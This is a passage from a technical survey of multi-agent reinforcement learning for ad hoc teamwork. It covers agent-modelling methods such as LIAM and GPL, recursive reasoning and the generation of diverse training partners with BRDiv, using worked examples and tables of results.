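Papoudakis and Albrecht also estimated how much information each vector contained about which training opponent was playing, on a scale with a maximum of 1.61. At the end of an episode of predator-prey, a chase task, the estimates were 1.41 for Grover's method, 1.39 for SMA2C and 0.85 for OMDDPG. OMDDPG still earned more reward than SMA2C against those same opponents, so identifying the opponent exactly may be less useful than it seems.

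### Local Information Agent Modelling

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a simpler method, Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM). All three were at Edinburgh, and the final version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. LIAM's encoder produces a single vector instead of a distribution:

```
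z_t = f(o_1, ..., o_t ; a_1, ..., a_t−1)

Loss = (1/H) Σ_t [ (ô_t − o′_t)² − log p(a′_t | z_t) ]
```

At each step t, the encoder f combines the controlled agent's latest observation o and previous action a with its memory of the episode to produce the vector z. The decoder uses z to produce ô, a reconstruction of what the other agent observed, and p, a probability for each action the other agent might take. The other agent's true observation and action are o′ and a′, and H is the length of the episode. The loss is low when the decoder reconstructs the observation accurately and gives a high probability to the action the other agent took.

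For example, suppose B's observation is a single number, 1 if it can see the large item and 0 if not. B can see the item and moves towards it. Early in the episode, A's vector leads the decoder to reconstruct the observation as 0.7 and give that move a probability of 0.5. The loss for this time step is 0.3² − log 0.5 ≈ 0.78. If a later vector leads the decoder to reconstruct the observation as 0.95 and give the move a probability of 0.9 in the same situation, the loss falls to about 0.11.

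The policy takes A's current observation and z. It learns by A2C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy along with a *critic*, a network that estimates future return. The policy and the encoder train at the same time, but unlike in SMA2C, the reward signal does not alter the encoder. After training, the designer discards the decoder, the only part that needed B's observations and actions as targets. A no longer needs the critic either, only the encoder and the policy, which both run on A's own information.

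This is an example of *centralised training with decentralised execution*, in which training uses information from all agents but each resulting policy needs only local information when used. Someone must still record what B observes during training, which is easy in a simulator but hard when B is a person. That restricts its use in robotics, where researchers are still interested in such models. A 2026 viewpoint by Albrecht and three co-authors, on the Autonomous Agents Research Group's publication list, names partner modelling as one of six design pillars for robots that work with people and other robots.

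### How well LIAM worked

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three environments, each with ten fixed policies for the other agents.

In double speaker-listener, two agents must each go to the landmark of their own colour. Each can see the other's colour but not its own, so they have to exchange messages. In level-based foraging, two agents collect four items on a 20-by-20 grid. The controlled agent sees only four squares in each direction, while its partner sees everything. In predator-prey, the controlled agent is the prey and faces three predators.

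They compared LIAM with five other methods, all trained with A2C:

| Method | What it learns | Other agent's data in training | Other agent's data in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAM | To reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions | Observations and actions | None |
| FIAM | The same, but from the other agent's own record | Observations and actions | Observations and actions |
| NAM | A policy with memory, but no explicit model | None | None |
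| VariBAD | To predict its own observations and rewards | None | None |
| CBAM | To identify which fixed policy it faces | The policy's identity | None |
| CARL | To match its own record with the other agent's from the same episode | Observations and actions | None |

FIAM shows roughly how well LIAM could do with full information, and NAM shows how well an agent does without an explicit model. Over five training runs per method, LIAM's average return was closer to FIAM's than to NAM's in all three environments, and in some cases nearly matched FIAM's. NAM's policy had memory, so memory alone can't explain LIAM's higher returns.

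CBAM performed almost as well as LIAM in double speaker-listener, where the policies were clearly distinct, but not in the other two environments. When Papoudakis and colleagues made 100 policies by combining ten ways of sending messages with ten ways of moving, LIAM's lead over CBAM grew significantly. LIAM doesn't need to tell all 100 apart, as long as its vector captures what the partner sees and what message it is sending.

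In double speaker-listener, LIAM's decoder identified the partner's action and the controlled agent's own colour with over 90% accuracy after ten steps. A random guess at the colour would be right a third of the time. In one episode, the agent was red but by the seventh step had misidentified its colour as blue, and it headed for the blue landmark. It sent several more messages, observed how its partner reacted, and then turned towards the red landmark. The decoder predicted actions less accurately in foraging and predator-prey, where the other agents were often out of view.

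The authors also trained six altered versions of LIAM in double speaker-listener. Returns fell significantly when the decoder reconstructed only observations or only actions, and when the encoder lacked either the agent's observations or its actions. A version that reconstructed only the agent's own experience did worst. A variational version also did worse than plain LIAM, probably because the penalty on its distribution was too restrictive. These results support LIAM's design in a task where an agent learns about itself by sending messages and observing the response, but they may not carry over to other tasks or methods. In the earlier tests of SMA2C, leaving out the agent's own actions made little difference in double speaker-listener but mattered in predator-prey.

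The main weakness of the evaluation, at least for ad hoc teamwork, is that LIAM faced the same policies in testing as in training. The results show that it can respond well to familiar behaviour without being told which behaviour it faces, but not that it can cooperate with strangers. The authors acknowledge two other limits. The other agent's actions must affect what the controlled agent observes, or the vector will only describe an average partner. They tested LIAM only with observations that were short lists of numbers, and reconstructing camera images might waste effort on irrelevant pixels.

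### Partners that adapt

LIAM's partners also never learn. Each chooses its action from its current observation by a fixed rule, so it can react to A, for instance by following it, but can't change how it reacts. The authors left partners that learn, and agents that try to deceive the model, to future work.

An agent can deal with a changing partner by combining evidence from past episodes with evidence from the current one. HOP, a method described in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024), infers other agents' goals this way. When it used only the current episode, it struggled against agents with fixed goals, because it started each episode with no estimate of which goal was likely. It did poorly with only past episodes when other agents' behaviour changed, as with LOLA, a learning algorithm that takes into account how its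 own updates affect what others learn.

A third version of HOP modelled other agents directly with a neural network, without inferring goals, and was at a disadvantage overall. The paper attributes this to short interactions, which provide too little data to update a network much. LIAM avoids this problem because only its vector changes during play. But it resets its memory at the start of every episode, so it would resemble the version of HOP that forgets past episodes.

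Partial observability makes adaptation harder to detect. If A reaches the middle and finds the large item gone, another agent may have taken it because of something A did earlier, or the item may have disappeared for unrelated reasons. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies learning against opponents that adapt to the learner, and identifies this mixture of the environment's effects and the opponent's response as a central difficulty. It gives algorithms that, unlike LIAM, have proven guarantees.

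*SOM* (2026) tests a language-model agent over repeated episodes against opponents that may be fixed, rule-based or adaptive.

### Partners that model the modeller

An adaptive partner, B, may also be modelling A. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that when all agents model one another, they face a complex hierarchy of beliefs. A's best choice depends on what B will do, which depends on what B thinks A will do, and so on. *Recursive reasoning* simulates this chain to a fixed depth.

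Suppose the grid holds an item worth 2 on the left and an item worth 1 on the right. Either agent can lift either item alone, but if both go to the same one, they block each other and get nothing. If A assumes that B chooses at random, going left earns A 1 on average and going right earns 0.5, so A goes left. If A assumes that B reasons the same way, it expects B to go left, so it goes right. If A assumes that B reasons one level further, it expects B to go right, so it goes left again.

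Deeper reasoning therefore helps only if A is right about how deeply B reasons. If both reason to the same depth, they always collide. As Albrecht and Stone observe, the method assumes that each agent believes it reasons more deeply than the other, but they can't both be right. It also assumes that the other agent acts rationally on its beliefs.

The best-known general version is the *interactive POMDP*, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. A has beliefs about the state of the grid and about possible models of B, and some of those models contain B's beliefs about A. To choose an action, A must solve B's decision problem under each model, along with any problems nested inside it. If A considers five models of B and each model contains five more, down to three levels, A must solve 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 problems before its own.

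A few levels of recursion may be enough. The survey cites Camerer and colleagues, who fitted a recursive model to a large collection of human play and found an average depth of 1.5. De Weerd and colleagues had artificial agents play games such as repeated rock-paper-scissors and found no significant benefit beyond level 2. Both results come from fairly simple settings.

Recursive reasoning and LIAM have nearly opposite strengths. An interactive POMDP can represent B's reasoning about A, but it requires A to know how B perceives the world. LIAM learns this from data but doesn't represent nested beliefs. If B changed its policy because it had worked out how A's model operates, LIAM's training would not have prepared A for the change.

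### When a model of the other agent helps

LIAM always reconstructs what the other agent currently observes and does. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues at Cambridge argue that no fixed choice of what to model suits every task. In rock-paper-scissors only the opponent's next action matters, while a chess player also has to think about later positions. They credit LIAM with removing the need for the other agent's data after training, but object that it fixes in advance what the vector should represent.

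Their alternative trains four encoders to predict the other agent's actions, its observations, future states and the controlled agent's own future rewards. Another network learns how much weight to give each encoder. They tested this mixture in level-based foraging, predator-prey, a simplified form of poker and a football game. It consistently matched or outperformed existing methods, and was more stable than any single encoder. In some environments, predicting future rewards was more useful than predicting actions or states. These results are evidence against LIAM's choice of prediction targets, but the new method keeps the rest of LIAM's approach, including the use of decoders only during training.

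In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) of Charles University in Prague tested a method related to LIAM, though not LIAM itself, in a game where two agents with limited vision compete for food. Their model produces a map of where the opponent is probably heading, and the agent's policy takes this map as an extra input. They had to train the model in advance because, in early trials, the agent learned to ignore the map while it was still uninformative and never learned to use it afterwards. LIAM trained stably without this step.

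On the map with widely scattered food, successfully trained agents with the model achieved 95% to 99.9% of the score expected between equal players. Agents without it achieved 77% to 88%. The advantage also held against a food-seeking opponent that the agent had not met in training. It disappeared where food was so dense that both kinds of agent did well. It generally also disappeared against an opponent that could see everything and chased the agent, because predicting where the opponent is heading adds little when the agent already knows it is the target.

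Petran and Edelkamp then blanked out the map after training. Where food was dense, the agent kept its advantage, so the model had mainly helped it to learn. Where food was scattered, the agent relied on the map during play, and more so when its vision was shorter. None of LIAM's six altered versions included this test. In double speaker-listener, LIAM's policy must be using its vector during play, because it has no other memory it could use to work out its own colour. In foraging and predator-prey, it is less clear how much of LIAM's advantage comes from predicting the other agents during play and how much from easier training.

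## What if teammates join and leave?

HBA and LIAM both assume that the same agents are present throughout an episode. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) says that most ad hoc teamwork methods also kept the number and types of teammates constant. But cars enter and leave a stretch of road, and a warehouse robot may leave to recharge halfway through a job. In *open ad hoc teamwork*, teammates may enter and leave during the task.

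A standard neural network can't easily handle this, because it takes a fixed number of inputs. If A's network needs five numbers to describe the grid and three more for each teammate, it needs 8 inputs with one teammate and 14 with three. A programmer can include enough inputs for the largest team expected and fill the unused ones with a dummy value such as −1. The network then has to learn what each input means, and it still can't handle a team larger than the programmer expected.

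The value of an action also depends on who is present. In the foraging round, going to the large item is worth 2 to A if B comes too, and nothing if B has left the grid. If a third agent, C, arrives and heads for the middle, going to the large item is worth 2 again. A has to work out within a few steps how C behaves.

In *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020) presented what they describe as the first algorithm designed for this problem. Three of the four authors were at Edinburgh, and Niklas Höpner was at Amsterdam. The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2021. It extends the formal model behind HBA so that the set of agents, and their types, can change at every step. The learner sees the full state and every agent's past actions, but not the other agents' types.

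### The components of Graph-based Policy Learning

Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) summarises each agent's behaviour so far in a vector, without using a list of types. At every step, a recurrent network (one with a memory) updates the vector using the agent's position and other features, along with shared information such as where the food is. The same network runs once per agent, so it works for any number of them. A newcomer's vector starts at zero, and GPL deletes the vector of an agent that leaves.

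A *graph neural network* then predicts what each teammate will do next. It treats the agents as points joined by lines, and passes information along the lines before making a prediction for each point. Because it uses the same small networks for every point and every line, an extra teammate adds calculations but no parameters. It outputs a probability q for each action of each teammate. The prediction for B can take C's behaviour into account, but GPL then treats their choices as independent.

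The last component estimates the *joint-action value*, which is the return the learner can expect if all the agents take a particular combination of actions. GPL splits this value into a term for each agent and a term for each pair:

```
Q(s, a) = Σ_j Q_j(a_j) + Σ_j<k Q_jk(a_j, a_k)
```

Q_j is what agent j's action contributes to the learner's return, and Q_jk is what the actions of j and k contribute in combination. All the terms depend on the agents' vectors, and therefore on the state s. One network computes every individual term and another computes every pair term.

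The learner can't use Q directly, because it has to act before it knows what the others will do. It needs the expected value of Q for each of its own actions, given the predicted actions of its teammates. Writing i for the learner, and letting j and k now stand only for teammates, the result is:

```
Q̄(s, a_i) = E[ Q(s, a) | a_i ]

           = Q_i(a_i)
             + Σ_j Σ_a_j q(a_j) [ Q_j(a_j) + Q_ij(a_i, a_j) ]
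             + Σ_j<k Σ_a_j,a_k q(a_j) q(a_k) Q_jk(a_j, a_k)
```

The second line follows because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. A term that involves only B's action is the same whatever C does, so C's probabilities add up to 1 and have no effect. A term for the pair B and C is weighted by the product of their probabilities, because GPL treats the two choices as independent.

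Splitting the value this way saves a lot of computation. Five agents with six actions each have 7,776 joint actions, but only 30 individual values and 360 pair values. The number of values grows with the square of the team size instead of exponentially.

### One decision, worked through

Take the foraging round again, with A as the learner and B as its only teammate. These terms reproduce A's rewards from the original table:

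| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| A goes to the large item | 0 |
| A takes its small item | 1 |
| B goes to the large item | 0 |
| B takes its small item | 0 |
| Both go to the large item | 2 |
| Any other pair of actions | 0 |

Suppose the graph network predicts that B will go to the large item with probability 0.7. Then

```
Q̄(large) = 0 + 0.7 × (0 + 2) + 0.3 × (0 + 0) = 1.4
Q̄(small) = 1 + 0.7 × (0 + 0) + 0.3 × (0 + 0) = 1.0
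```

and A goes to the large item.

Now suppose B's small item blocks a path A will need later, so A gains 0.5 whenever B removes it. The term for B taking its small item rises to 0.5, and both totals rise by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, to 1.55 and 1.15. A's choice doesn't change, because B's individual term adds the same amount to each of A's options. In training, the term still lets GPL attribute part of A's return to B's action.

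GPL trains the graph network by comparing its predictions with what teammates did. The loss is −log q for each observed action, as in LIAM's decoder. GPL trains the value networks by comparing Q for the actions that everyone took with a target, r + γ max Q̄(s′, a), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the learner's best next action. If A expected 1.5 from meeting B in the middle and received 2, the correction applies to A's term, B's term and the pair's term. Ordinary Q-learning has no terms for other agents, so it would apply the whole correction to the value of A's action. Training the value networks requires only the learner's own reward, not its teammates'.

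Rahman and colleagues tested two versions of GPL. GPL-Q takes the action with the highest value, except when it explores at random during training. GPL-SPI chooses at random but favours actions with higher values.

### How well GPL worked

The experiments used three environments in which the learner could see everything. In level-based foraging, agents had 50 steps to collect three items on an 8-by-8 grid. In Wolfpack, hunters chased prey that had learned to escape. A capture took at least two hunters and earned each of them a reward of twice the number of hunters involved. A hunter that stood next to the prey alone lost 0.5. In FortAttack, the learner was one of several guards who had to shoot attackers to keep them out of a fort for 200 steps.

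In foraging, a teammate stayed for 15 to 25 steps, then left and waited 10 to 20 steps before it could return. These periods were slightly longer in Wolfpack. In FortAttack, agents left when an opponent shot them and came back later. Each arriving agent received a random type from a fixed pool. In foraging and Wolfpack, the pool held nine types, mostly simple rules. Teams had up to three agents in training and five in testing, and in FortAttack these limits applied to each side.

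The table gives average returns in testing, over eight training runs per method.

| Method | How it differs from GPL | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPL-SPI | – | 2.40 | 37.61 | 16.82 |
| GPL-Q | – | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| GNN-AM | Graph network, with predicted actions only as extra inputs | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| GNN | Graph network, no predicted actions | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
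| QL-AM | Fixed-length input, with predicted actions as extra inputs | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| QL | Fixed-length input, no predicted actions | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| MADDPG | Learned with its own team, fixed-length input | 0.91 | 19.20 | −4.83 |
| DGN | Learned with its own team, graph network | 0.64 | 2.18 | −5.98 |

GPL had the highest average in all three environments. Its lead was smallest in foraging, where only GPL-SPI was significantly better than all four single-agent alternatives (QL, QL-AM, GNN and GNN-AM). Those four had learned about as well as GPL in foraging with up to three agents, but they fell behind when the teams grew. GNN and GNN-AM, which use graph networks, fell behind less than QL and QL-AM.

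Predicting teammates' actions helped less reliably when the predictions were extra inputs. It raised the graph network's return in Wolfpack from 8.88 to 30.87, but lowered QL's from 20.57 to 14.24. A network that receives predictions as inputs has to learn how to use them, and what it learns with three agents may not work with five. GPL's formula uses the predictions as weights, which is correct for any team size as long as the value splits into individual and pair terms.

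For foraging and Wolfpack, Rahman and colleagues searched for training settings that suited QL and used them for every method, which probably put GPL at a disadvantage. In FortAttack they couldn't find settings with which QL learned at all, so they used settings that suited GPL. The large gap in FortAttack is therefore less conclusive than the one in Wolfpack.

Unfamiliar teammates can't fully explain the low scores of MADDPG and DGN. These algorithms train a whole team together, and Rahman and colleagues attribute the poor results to then placing one member among strangers. But in teams of up to five, MADDPG averaged only −1.15 in Wolfpack with the partners it had trained with, far below its 19.20 with strangers. DGN did better with its own partners in foraging and Wolfpack, though not in FortAttack. Some of the failure must come from the larger teams or from poor learning during training.

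### Learning from what teammates do

To find out why GPL did well, Rahman and colleagues looked at its pair terms in FortAttack. They saved the learner at regular points in training and calculated the average value it gave to a guard shooting at an attacker within range. This average had a correlation of 0.85 with the learner's return.

Their explanation is that the learner learns the value of shooting from other guards. An untrained guard rarely gets an attacker in its sights, and a trained attacker will probably shoot it first. But if another guard shoots an attacker and the fort survives, GPL raises the pair term for that guard and attacker. The same network computes the pair terms for the learner, which is also a guard, so its estimate of the value of shooting rises too. Later in training, GPL also learned to give lower values to guards within an attacker's range.

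The four single-agent alternatives had no pair terms to examine, so the authors compared the overall values these methods gave to different situations. QL and QL-AM gave lower values when at least one guard had an attacker in range, while GNN and GNN-AM mostly gave the same value either way.

A correlation of 0.85 can't show that the pair terms caused the improvement, since both could rise because training was going well. The comparison with GNN-AM is better evidence, because that method has a graph network and predicted actions but no joint-action value. A more direct test would give each agent its own pair network, so that the learner couldn't benefit from what GPL had learned about other guards, but the comparison doesn't include such a version.

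### When the learner can't see the whole team

GPL originally needed to see every teammate. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) removed that requirement. If B disappears from view, A now has to consider whether B is still on the grid and, if so, where it is and what it is doing. The paper, by three Edinburgh researchers and Höpner, appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023.

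By Bayes' rule, the new belief is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability of the teammates' last actions, the probability that those actions led to the new state and team, and the probability of what the learner now sees. Calculating this exactly is usually impossible, so the paper tries three approximations.

AE-GPL, the simplest, compresses the learner's observations and actions into a single vector for each teammate, much as LIAM does. VAE-GPL produces a probability distribution over vectors, draws several samples from it and averages the resulting action values.

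PF-GPL keeps a set of *particles*, each of which is a complete guess about who is present, where they are, what they just did and what types they have. At each step, it picks particles in proportion to their weights, updates the guesses, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest observation. Suppose B is near the large item in one particle, which makes going there worth 1.8 to A, and gone in another, which makes it worth 0. If the particles' weights are 0.6 and 0.4, going there is worth 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 on average, just enough for A to choose the large item over the small one.

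Like LIAM, all three methods need the hidden information only during training.

The tests used foraging and Wolfpack with limited vision, and a navigation task in which two agents had to reach two destinations at the same time. The learner lost 0.2 reward if it reached one destination while the other was empty, and it often couldn't see the other one. With the teammates used in training, VAE-GPL did best in foraging and Wolfpack, and AE-GPL did best in navigation.

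The next table shows average returns with types of teammate that were absent from training, a test closer to ad hoc teamwork. GPL-Q is the original method, given the learner's partial observations instead of the full state. DVRL and PPO are single-agent algorithms that don't model teammates.

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-GPL | 0.80 | 23.32 | 0.17 |
| AE-GPL | 0.76 | 23.78 | 0.24 |
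| GPL-Q | 0.77 | 21.28 | 0.07 |
| PF-GPL, ten particles | 0.61 | 18.12 | 0.02 |
| DVRL | 0.07 | 19.29 | −0.11 |
| PPO | 0.03 | 18.43 | −0.24 |

The differences among the top three are mostly within the margin of error, so these results don't show which kind of belief is best. Even GPL-Q, which has no method for handling hidden information, did about as well as the others in foraging, probably because its recurrent network retains past observations. The results are clearer for DVRL and PPO, which did well in foraging with familiar teammates but earned almost no reward there with new ones. Modelling teammates evidently helped the learner work with new ones, although a poor model can be worse than none, as with the particle method, which both single-agent algorithms beat in Wolfpack.

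Rahman and colleagues also checked how well each method reconstructed the information hidden from the agent. PF-GPL was the most accurate about which teammates were present, but it earned some of the lowest returns. It was the worst at predicting teammates' actions, and accuracy in those predictions tracked returns most closely. In navigation, AE-GPL was also the best at reconstructing the state, which fits its lead there. The check used only one episode per environment, so it explains these results better than it supports a general rule. PF-GPL might improve with more computing power, because its returns in foraging and Wolfpack rose as the number of particles increased from one to ten.

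### A game-theoretic account of GPL

GPL's sum of individual and pair terms is convenient, but the original paper gives little theoretical reason to expect it to suit teamwork. Wang, Li and colleagues, working at Manchester, Freiburg and Aalto, tried to supply one in *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024).

They start from a kind of game in which each agent's preference for a team is the sum of what it gains from each other member. If A gains 2 from working with B and 1 from working with C, its preference for a team of all three is 3. A division into teams is stable if no group could break away and make at least one of its members better off without making any of them worse off. When every pair of agents values each other equally, any division that maximises the total of all preferences is stable.

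Wang and colleagues let these preferences depend on the state and on what the agents do, and allow the team to change at each step. The learner can't choose its teammates, but its actions affect how much they benefit from working with it. Wang and colleagues prove that GPL's joint-action value equals the long-run sum of all current agents' preferences. On this account, a learner that maximises this value keeps each temporary team as stable as possible. They also use the theory to develop an algorithm, CIAO, which adds a constraint on GPL's value terms and an extra penalty in training. They tested CIAO in foraging and Wolfpack.

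The proof clarifies what GPL computes, but "stability" here measures how compatible the agents' actions are, and can't be used to predict who will leave. In GPL's foraging and Wolfpack tests, a timer removes teammates regardless of how well the team is doing, and most teammates follow fixed rules that involve no preferences about the team. The theory also requires that each pair of agents value each other equally and that the learner see the full state.

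### Several learners among strangers

GPL controls one agent, but a company might send several of its own robots to work with another company's. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, Sony AI and SparkCognition studied this case in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024). Rahman, lead author on both GPL papers, was at Texas by then and co-authored the paper.

The researchers use a small game to show why copying a single-agent policy to several robots isn't enough. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one chooses 1. Each stranger independently chooses 1 with probability 1/3. In a team of two strangers and one learner, the probability that neither stranger chooses 1 is 4/9, and so is the probability that exactly one does. The team therefore wins with probability 4/9 whichever number the learner chooses.

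With one stranger and two learners that both choose 1 with probability *p*, the team wins with probability (1 − *p*)(1 + 3*p*)/3. The maximum is again 4/9, at *p* = 1/3. But if one learner always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which has probability 2/3. The learners do better by dividing the roles, which a policy for a lone learner isn't designed to do.

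Their method, POAM, gives each learner an encoder like LIAM's, which produces a vector describing the rest of the team. All the learners share the same networks, and the critic also learns from the strangers' experience, because the strangers are more competent early in training. In simple simulated tasks and the combat game StarCraft II, POAM usually learned faster and reached higher returns than the alternatives, and it did better with unfamiliar teammates than versions without an agent model.

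Sharing a network could be a handicap in the game above, because two learners with identical inputs would choose 1 with the same probability. They could divide the roles only if their observations or histories differed.

POAM also handles a weaker kind of openness than GPL. The numbers of learners and strangers vary between episodes, but no agent joins or leaves during one.

More recent work applies game theory to teams with several learners. *Shapley Machine* (2025) bases its method on the *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the group could assemble. For example, if any two of three identical agents can lift an item, the second to arrive adds all the value. Each agent is second in a third of the possible orders, so each receives a third of the credit.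 *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also divides the problem using cooperative games, with a separate game for each state.

### What GPL still assumes about teammates

GPL can handle teammates leaving, but it assumes that each one keeps the same policy from when it enters until it leaves, so it may not handle teammates that learn. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that real teammates may update their policies, which would bring back non-stationarity. They suggest that the learner could test whether a teammate still matches anything it knows, and cite a statistical test that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy devised.

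GPL also keeps no information about agents that leave and return, because it sets the vector of every agent that joins to zero. This discarded nothing useful in the experiments, where returning agents received a new random type. In a real team, a robot that comes back from recharging is likely to behave as it did before, and GPL would have to learn its behaviour again.

Splitting the value into pairs can give the wrong answer when a reward depends on three or more agents together. Suppose A has learned from rounds with one teammate that meeting someone at the large item is worth 2. B and C are now both present, and each will go there with probability 0.27. Adding the two pair terms gives 2 × 0.27 × 2 = 1.08, so A goes to the large item. But if both teammates come, A still receives 2, not 4. The true value is 2 × (1 − 0.73²) ≈ 0.93, and A should have taken its small item. Training with three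 agents could reduce this error, but no set of individual and pair terms can represent these rewards exactly. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can lower returns, and suggest learning which agents to connect instead of connecting them all.

Both versions of GPL choose from a short list of actions, such as moving one square, so they would need changes to control a robot's motors directly. The largest test teams had five agents a side, and how well the method scales beyond that is an open question. The learner also needs to have practised with teammates that behave like the ones it will meet. Someone has to supply these practice partners, although their types don't have to be written into the learner.

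## Where do the practice partners come from?

Researchers can write practice partners by hand for a small grid game, as they mostly did for GPL's foraging and Wolfpack tests. This is much harder for a complex task, so they have looked for ways to generate partners automatically.

The choice of partners matters because a learner only practises the responses that its partners call for. In the grid with one large item on the left and one on the right, both agents earn 2 if they lift the same item. If every practice partner goes left, A can earn the full reward in training by always going left, without learning to watch where its partner is heading. It will then earn nothing with a partner that goes right. Adding more partners doesn't help if they all go left, even if they take different routes.

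### Superficial and useful differences

Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) call the difference between two partners *superficial* if the same best response suits both. Their paper, *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. Three of the four authors were at Edinburgh, and Arrasy Rahman had moved to Texas.

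Earlier methods could produce partners that differed only superficially, because they measured how differently the partners act. TrajeDi, by Lupu and colleagues, favours sets of partners that follow different paths. Any-Play, by Lucas and Allen, trains a classifier to tell the partners apart and rewards each partner for being easy to recognise. Ten partners that all go left, each by a different route, could do well on either measure.

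Best-Response Diversity (BRDiv) instead measures how much reward the partners earn with one another's best responses. It arranges these returns in a *cross-play matrix* C, where C_ij is the return when partner i plays with the best response to partner j. The objective is:

```
BRDiv = Σ_i C_ii + Σ_i≠j (C_ii − C_ij) + Σ_i≠j (C_ii − C_ji)
```

The first sum is high when every partner does well with its own best response, so it favours competent partners. The second is high when each partner does much better with its own response than with the other responses. The third is high when each response does much better with its own partner than with the other partners.

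For example, suppose a program generates two partners that both go to the left item, by different routes. Either response suits either partner:

| | Response to partner 1 | Response to partner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1** | 2 | 2 |
| **Partner 2** | 2 | 2 |

Now suppose that partner 1 goes left and partner 2 goes right, so each needs its own response:

| | Response to partner 1 | Response to partner 2 |
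|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1** | 2 | 0 |
| **Partner 2** | 0 | 2 |

The diagonal adds up to 4 in both matrices. In the first, all the differences are 0, so the score is 4. In the second, each of the four differences is 2, so the score is 4 + 8 = 12. BRDiv therefore selects the second pair, which would teach A to go both ways.

### Training partners and responses together

Nobody knows the best responses in advance, so the method trains them at the same time as the partners. To generate K partners, it trains 2K policies, one for each partner and one for each response. A single critic takes both agents' histories as input and estimates every entry of the matrix.

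The method collects experience from *self-play*, in which a partner plays with its own response, and *cross-play*, in which it plays with the response to a different partner. The training algorithm is a multi-agent version of A2C, which normally makes an action more likely when it leads to a higher return than the critic predicted. Here, such an action becomes more likely in self-play but less likely in cross-play, because the objective gives each self-play return (a diagonal entry) a weight of 2K − 1, where K is the number of partners, and each cross-play return (an off-diagonal entry) a weight of −2.

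With two partners, those weights are 3 and −2. If partner 1 earns 0.5 more than expected with its own response, the update makes their actions more likely, with a strength of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If partner 1 earns the same excess with partner 2's response, the update makes their actions less likely, with a strength of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The updates therefore push two partners that both start out going left toward different behaviour, as long as each can still earn a high return with its own response.

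Rahman and colleagues then gave the generated partners and responses to a learner that uses an existing method, PLASTIC-Policy. The learner estimates which known partner its current teammate most resembles and chooses its actions accordingly. The generated partners therefore serve the same purpose as HBA's hand-written types.

### When BRDiv helped

The experiments used three two-player environments:

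| Environment | Task | Partners generated | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Reaching | Meet in a corner of a 5-by-5 grid; two corners are worth 1 and two are worth 0.75 | 4 | 16 million |
| Level-based foraging | Collect three items on a 6-by-6 grid, each of which needs both agents | 6 | 200 million |
| Simple Cooking | Chop a tomato, blend a carrot, put both on a plate and serve it | 8 | 200 million |

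Rahman and colleagues compared BRDiv with Any-Play, five settings of TrajeDi, and a version that trained each pair independently with no measure of diversity. They ran each method five times, then tested the learners with hand-written partners, partners from the other methods, and partners from separate runs of the same method.

In Cooperative Reaching and foraging, BRDiv's learners significantly outperformed all the others in both tests. Across methods, the BRDiv score of a set of partners correlated with the learner's return when paired with hand-written test partners, at 0.77 in Cooperative Reaching and 0.80 in foraging. The other methods sometimes found a good set of partners by chance, so their results varied more from run to run.

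This advantage held for unseen teammates that were near-optimal. In Cooperative Reaching, BRDiv did not do best with two hand-written partners that follow the learner instead of choosing a corner themselves. In Simple Cooking, its learners earned less reward than the other methods' learners when paired with hand-written chefs that each do only part of the job.

The cause seems to be that BRDiv's partners were too good. Paired with their own responses, they finished the dish in 17 to 20 steps. Any-Play's pairs took 30 to 35, and pairs from TrajeDi's three middle settings took 53 to 233. These weaker partners stopped working, or repeatedly put an item down and picked it up again, so a learner that trained with them got practice finishing the job alone.

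Rahman and colleagues argue that such poor teammates are rare in many realistic applications, because ad hoc teamwork assumes a minimum level of competence. That seems optimistic for robots that work with people. Rahman and colleagues also note that players in a pick-up football match range from amateurs to professionals, and that BRDiv can't generate this variety.

The method is also hard to extend to larger teams. Four kinds of partner can fill three teammate positions in 64 ways, and this number grows exponentially with team size.

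### How many partners are enough?

In the original foraging round, B can go to the large item with any probability between 0 and 1, so it has infinitely many possible policies. If A must choose before it sees B move, it needs only two responses, going to the large item or taking its small one, because one of them is always a best response.

Rahman, Cui and Stone build on this idea in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023). They worked at Texas, and Stone was also at Sony AI. A *coverage set* contains a best response to every possible partner. It is *minimum* if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. Ideally, each policy in a minimum coverage set would be the best response to at least one practice partner.

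BRDiv can miss some of them. In one of the paper's games, two agents each go to a corner of a grid, and their reward depends on the pair of corners they reach:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
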